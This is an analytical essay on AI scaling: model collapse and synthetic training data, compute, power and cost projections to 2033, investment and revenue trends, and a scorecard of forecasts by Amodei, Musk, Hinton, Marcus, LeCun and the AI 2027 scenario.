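Models can also write training text, but they may pass on their own errors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models' predictions got worse, a decline the researchers called model collapse. By the fifth generation, a prompt about the builders of medieval churches produced a remark about something translated into more than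 100 languages.

Part of the cause is sampling. If one document in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained on its output. Rare knowledge therefore disappears first, and each generation of models produces more uniform text.

This kind of collapse depends on throwing away the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that loss rose when new text replaced the old data in each round, but stayed level or fell when they added the new text to the old data. Earlier researchers had proved that, in a simplified model, error grows without limit if new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser and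 colleagues proved that it stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when accumulation prevents collapse, a model trained on the mixture can do worse than one trained on real data alone.

Developers need synthetic text to be useful for training, and whether it is depends on the kind of text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no better than training on the originals. Textbook-style text written from scratch by a model did worse, and even mixtures containing it showed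 signs of collapse. Synthetic text also seemed to help larger models less.

The largest open test is more encouraging. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained four models on 22 trillion tokens each, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The team had started with 6.75 trillion tokens of web text, less than 1 trillion of it in the top quality tier. It did not check most of the synthetic answers, because a solution with one wrong step still contains thousands of useful tokens. The hard part was keeping the text varied. The team measured variety by how much the text compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. The finished models compete with other strong open models of their size.

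Nearly half of a large pretraining run can therefore be synthetic. But Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS generated the mathematical solutions, so the result mainly shows that a developer can use synthetic data to catch up with existing models. A company that already has the best model has no better one to learn from, though it can still make progress in mathematics and code, where a program can pick out the correct answers.

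*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text, with 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than competing models. The small models did best in their size classes on a test of factual accuracy, and the study recommends using sources such as Wikipedia as seeds for generating the text. Small models, at least, can apparently perform well when their training text is generated from a small amount of good human writing.

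### Four limits on computing power

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The analysis estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations | Situation in late 2026 |
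|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30, spread over several sites | The largest sites use about one gigawatt and take about two years to build |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Web text is running short, but developers make trillions of synthetic tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | The largest known run is thousands of times smaller |

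Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model and between chips. A model has to finish one batch of text before it can adjust its parameters and start the next. Developers can process more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size, enlarging the batch helps less and less.

As far as outsiders can tell, growth has kept up with the forecast. Epoch AI's largest estimate of the computing power used in a training run is still the one for Grok 4, released in mid-2025. If computing power grew fivefold a year from that level, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would come in early 2029. But companies publish little about their training, so outsiders might not yet see a slowdown since Grok 4.

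Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold. Leading developers have kept up that pace partly by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's supply.

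Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, developers do better to wait for newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

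Chip makers are still expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. But larger expansions take longer to arrange. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent a few chips almost at once, while a very large data centre takes two to three years and a new cutting-edge chip factory, at the $300 billion level of investment, takes four to five. Investors therefore have to commit money years before they know how good the resulting models will be.

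### The cost and power of a run in 2030

A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, is a convenient starting point. Epoch AI puts its power at about 1.1 gigawatts, its capital cost at $35 billion and its computing power at about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the site ran at 40% of its peak for 100 days, it would do

700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 operations

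The run forecast for 2030 is 83 times as large. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would provide 2.7 times as much computing, and using less precise arithmetic would double that, so the system itself would need to be about 15 times as powerful. If current trends hold, a dollar will buy about 5 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2026, and a unit of electricity will power about 2.7 times as much. The system would then cost about $110 billion and use about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also estimated 6 gigawatts in 2024, starting from an older Meta model.

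If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year after 2030, developers would already have lengthened their training runs and switched to less precise arithmetic, so only better hardware would hold down cost and power use.

| Year | Operations | Cost of the system | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | $110 billion | 6 gigawatts |
| 2031 | 10^30 | $365 billion | 25 gigawatts |
| 2032 | 5 × 10^30 | $1.2 trillion | 96 gigawatts |
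| 2033 | 2.5 × 10^31 | $4.1 trillion | 370 gigawatts |

US power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. A training run in 2030 looks feasible for a very rich company, but after three more years of the same growth, a run would need most of a large country's electricity. The table's figures are rough, and a company could reuse the system for later models, but halving every figure would delay the problem by only about half a year.

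### Whether investors will keep paying

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast left open whether anyone would spend the money, but so far companies have. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. In May, Epoch AI estimated that investment in AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

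Companies are borrowing more to pay for this. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was more likely to spread.

An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for new data centres, though they don't stop those already under construction.

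Revenue is the best argument that investors will keep funding AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales projected over a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that it was near $45 billion by May. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

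That is only about a tenth of the year's investment, though much of that investment also serves other businesses, such as advertising and ordinary cloud computing. If their combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in the second half of 2028. Not all of this revenue would be profit, because both companies spend heavily on computing to serve their customers.

### The forecast slowdown after 2028

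*Slowdown After 2028* estimates the cost of a leading training system at $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is much higher than in the worked example, mainly because the post assumes a larger run that lasts only a few months. It describes spending $140 billion as borderline plausible, but $770 billion as unlikely unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. To buy a $770 billion system every two years with a quarter of its revenue, a company would need revenue of about $1.5 trillion a year.

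If spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. The post estimates that growth would slow from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. Its author expects compute to increase roughly 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Chip makers could give up some of their large profit margins, but the author calculates in the comments that even a 60% cut in costs would bring that date forward by less than three years.

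Epoch AI also expects the growth of compute to slow within a few years unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy, but it sees no reason to expect that growth to stop abruptly. Even if companies spent the same amount every year, they would still add chips, and each year's chips would be better. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for current trends to continue until the end of the decade. It names investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a change, along with automated research, which could speed up progress.

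### Whether better methods can replace compute

A slowdown in compute matters less if developers keep finding ways to use it more efficiently. With algorithmic progress at threefold a year, effective compute now grows 15-fold a year. If raw compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold, and a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years instead of 20 months. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, in which case effective compute would grow 14-fold a year even after the slowdown.

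This reply depends on researchers continuing to find better methods at the same rate without the extra compute. They find these methods largely through experiments, which Epoch AI estimates account for about a third of AI's power demand. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. Progress would then slow from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, effective compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase in effective compute would take more than five years.

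The same commenter expects a delay before any slowdown becomes obvious, because companies need time to learn to use the computers they already have. If compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

AI agents doing research might get more out of each experiment, as AI assistance already seems to have done at Anthropic. More efficient methods would also reduce the computing power that some experiments need. But the agents also need chips, and a method that works in a small model still has to be tested in a large one. With a fixed supply of chips, a company could run more agents and experiments only by training smaller models or serving fewer customers.

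## How forecasts from each side have fared

Many predictions by advocates and sceptics of scaling can now be checked. To score a prediction, a reader needs a date, a measure and a threshold, as in "OpenAI and Anthropic will have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026". No event could clearly prove "AGI is near" or "scaling is hitting a wall" wrong, because neither claim specifies any of these.

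Some forecasts can be tested in only one direction. If someone claims that language models will never do a certain thing, one success refutes the claim, but no amount of waiting confirms it. The reverse is true of the claim that AI will eventually match people, which success would confirm but no delay could refute.

Few forecasters in this field score themselves regularly, but the annual State of AI Report (2026) ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and publicly grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

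### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored people's expectations against 18 months of AI progress. He included AI researchers, company leaders, the general public, himself, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
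| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
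| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though slightly. Developments they predicted in six months usually took six to 18 months.

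Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also underestimated small gains from low scores. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, but a model that improves this much has doubled its successes and will soon reach 16% if it keeps doubling them.

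The table makes forecasters look worse than they were because its rows are not independent. Improved reasoning raised scores on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so one surprise counts several times. Most of the questions also concern mathematics, code and revenue, where growth was unusually fast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on the wider economy's output or employment by now. Todd may even have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, more than double the July figure.

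Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers an earlier survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). So people who already expected fast progress forecast test scores fairly well, but even they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

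Expertise hasn't always made forecasts more accurate. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

### Amodei on who writes the code

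The best-known dated forecast by an advocate comes from a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. His further claim that AI "may be" writing essentially all code in twelve months is too hedged to score.

The 90% forecast set a date and a threshold, but it is hard to check because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or what counted as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, charitably assumed that he meant his own company's. Seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Counting single-use scripts as well, the share was probably closer to 90%. Amodei had said that the forecast was "absolutely true"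 at Anthropic, then narrowed this to many of its teams, but Greenblatt judged the forecast probably false.

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. He took the forecast to mean a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure. Forecasters can compare two predictions in bits, where a one-bit advantage means having given the actual outcome twice the probability. Greenblatt thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means he would have given failure a chance of just over 70%. That is a modest penalty, since a single miss is weak evidence against someone who gave it a 35% chance.

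Anthropic did reach the threshold later. In January, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share was between 70% and 90%. In May, Anthropic put it above 80%. At about the same time, Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* reported that the company's finance chief had said "90%-plus". The company's amended share-sale filing gives more than 90% for September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Amodei's forecast for his own company therefore came true eight to twelve months late, which fits Todd's rule for company leaders.

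EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share of code written by AI across the industry remains unmeasured. Professionals in one survey estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with an average of 42% of their code in 2025. Fortune cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States.

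Even a correct forecast would have revealed little about programmers' jobs. If an engineer writes as much code as ever and an agent adds nine times as much, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineer's work. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) makes a similar point, that people use AI to create software nobody would otherwise have written.

Amodei's view of his wider record is harder to test. In February 2026 he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". At the pace METR has measured since 2023, a time horizon of one hour would grow to nearly 50 hours in two years.

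### Missed dates and misjudged jobs

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. An anonymous scorecard, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), marks this as missed. Musk didn't specify how to measure "smarter", and computers have been better than any human at chess for decades. The verdict is fair if "smarter" covers the ordinary things people do, because AI agents still got simple errands wrong in 2025.

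The same scorecard counts Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site selects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to how well advocates forecast in general.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, wrongly predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which he explained that cheaper scan reading led hospitals to do more scans, not to employ fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He now says the prediction was "way early". Hinton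 had forecast what machines would be able to do and assumed that job losses would follow, without checking what else the job involved.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is unusually easy to score because its predictions include numbers and months. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* cites, as one reason to trust him, a 2021 post in which he described the next few years of AI in a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable way.

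| Item | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies |
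| China merges its main AI projects | Mid-2026 | Had not happened by then |

The project converts such comparisons into a pace. Roughly, if something takes nine months instead of the scenario's six, events are moving at two-thirds of the scenario's speed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

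By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. It had also stopped counting its benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench that had missed badly, and some forecasts about computing power. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in scoring. The project considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen to track this showed no increase.

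This is a good record for such a detailed story, and Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. But its most important prediction is not due yet. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from automating all programming to superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best people at nearly everything. The writers have changed their timelines a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier.

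A forum post, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the main predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clear miss was his expectation that open-source models would fade.

### Marcus's lists and LeCun's "never"

Gary Marcus's clearest forecasting failure was in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthroughs that AI made the following year. According to Todd, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

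Marcus did better on pure scaling. In early 2025 he argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had borne out his 2022 essay, which questioned whether larger models alone would lead to human-like intelligence. Companies had turned to new techniques such as reasoning, and models still made things up. He conceded that he hadn't foreseen how well OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, might work. He also counted the rule-based rewards used to train DeepSeek's R1 as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which he defines very broadly.

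He was half right about the business. He expected several companies to reach the same level, with no lasting advantage and strong competition on price, and the leading companies are close together. But he also described language models as largely a commodity, which fits poorly with the growth in Anthropic's revenue since then.

His predictions for particular years have mostly been safe. For 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive, that agents would be heavily hyped but remain unreliable, and that nobody would release a humanoid robot capable of general housework. He was right about AGI and robots. He was also right about general assistants, which few people used, but coding agents took off. Anyone who predicts each year that AGI won't arrive that year will be right until it does, so these successes deserve less credit than a correct forecast of something surprising.

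Marcus took more of a risk in a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They listed ten tasks in December 2024, and Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. One task, turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, looks much easier now than it did then. Others, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, are still hard to judge.

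Yann LeCun has made bolder claims without dates. In a January 2022 podcast he described an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. They may have seen discussions of his example, and newer models also train on images and video, so they are a poor test of what text alone can teach. Even so, chatbots took only about a year to solve a problem that LeCun thought no amount of scaling would solve. His 2024 view that language models were no good at mathematics also proved wrong.

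His doubts about household robots have held up much better. The sceptics' warnings about errors have too, since OpenAI's agents still often fail at everyday research work.

### How far a good record can be trusted

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, but sees little sign yet of the growth, job losses and upheaval that many people expected. The success of one kind of forecast is therefore weak evidence for the other kind.

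The accuracy of short-term forecasts is weak evidence about how long a trend will last. Someone who expects rapid progress until 2035 and someone who expects it to end in 2029 would have made the same forecast for 2026, so the results for 2026 can't show which of them is right. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected them sooner.

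Todd's rule for company leaders also hasn't been tested over several years. It is based on promises about the next six months, and it allows for them to take up to three times as long as predicted. In March 2025, Amodei was 70% to 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years. Under Todd's rule, his two-year estimate could take up to six years, which gives a range of 2027 to 2031.

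In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus calls projections that AGI was near "widely off the mark". That judgment is fair for Musk's forecast for 2025 but premature for many others. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will have clearly failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do things such as fully or almost fully automate AI research.
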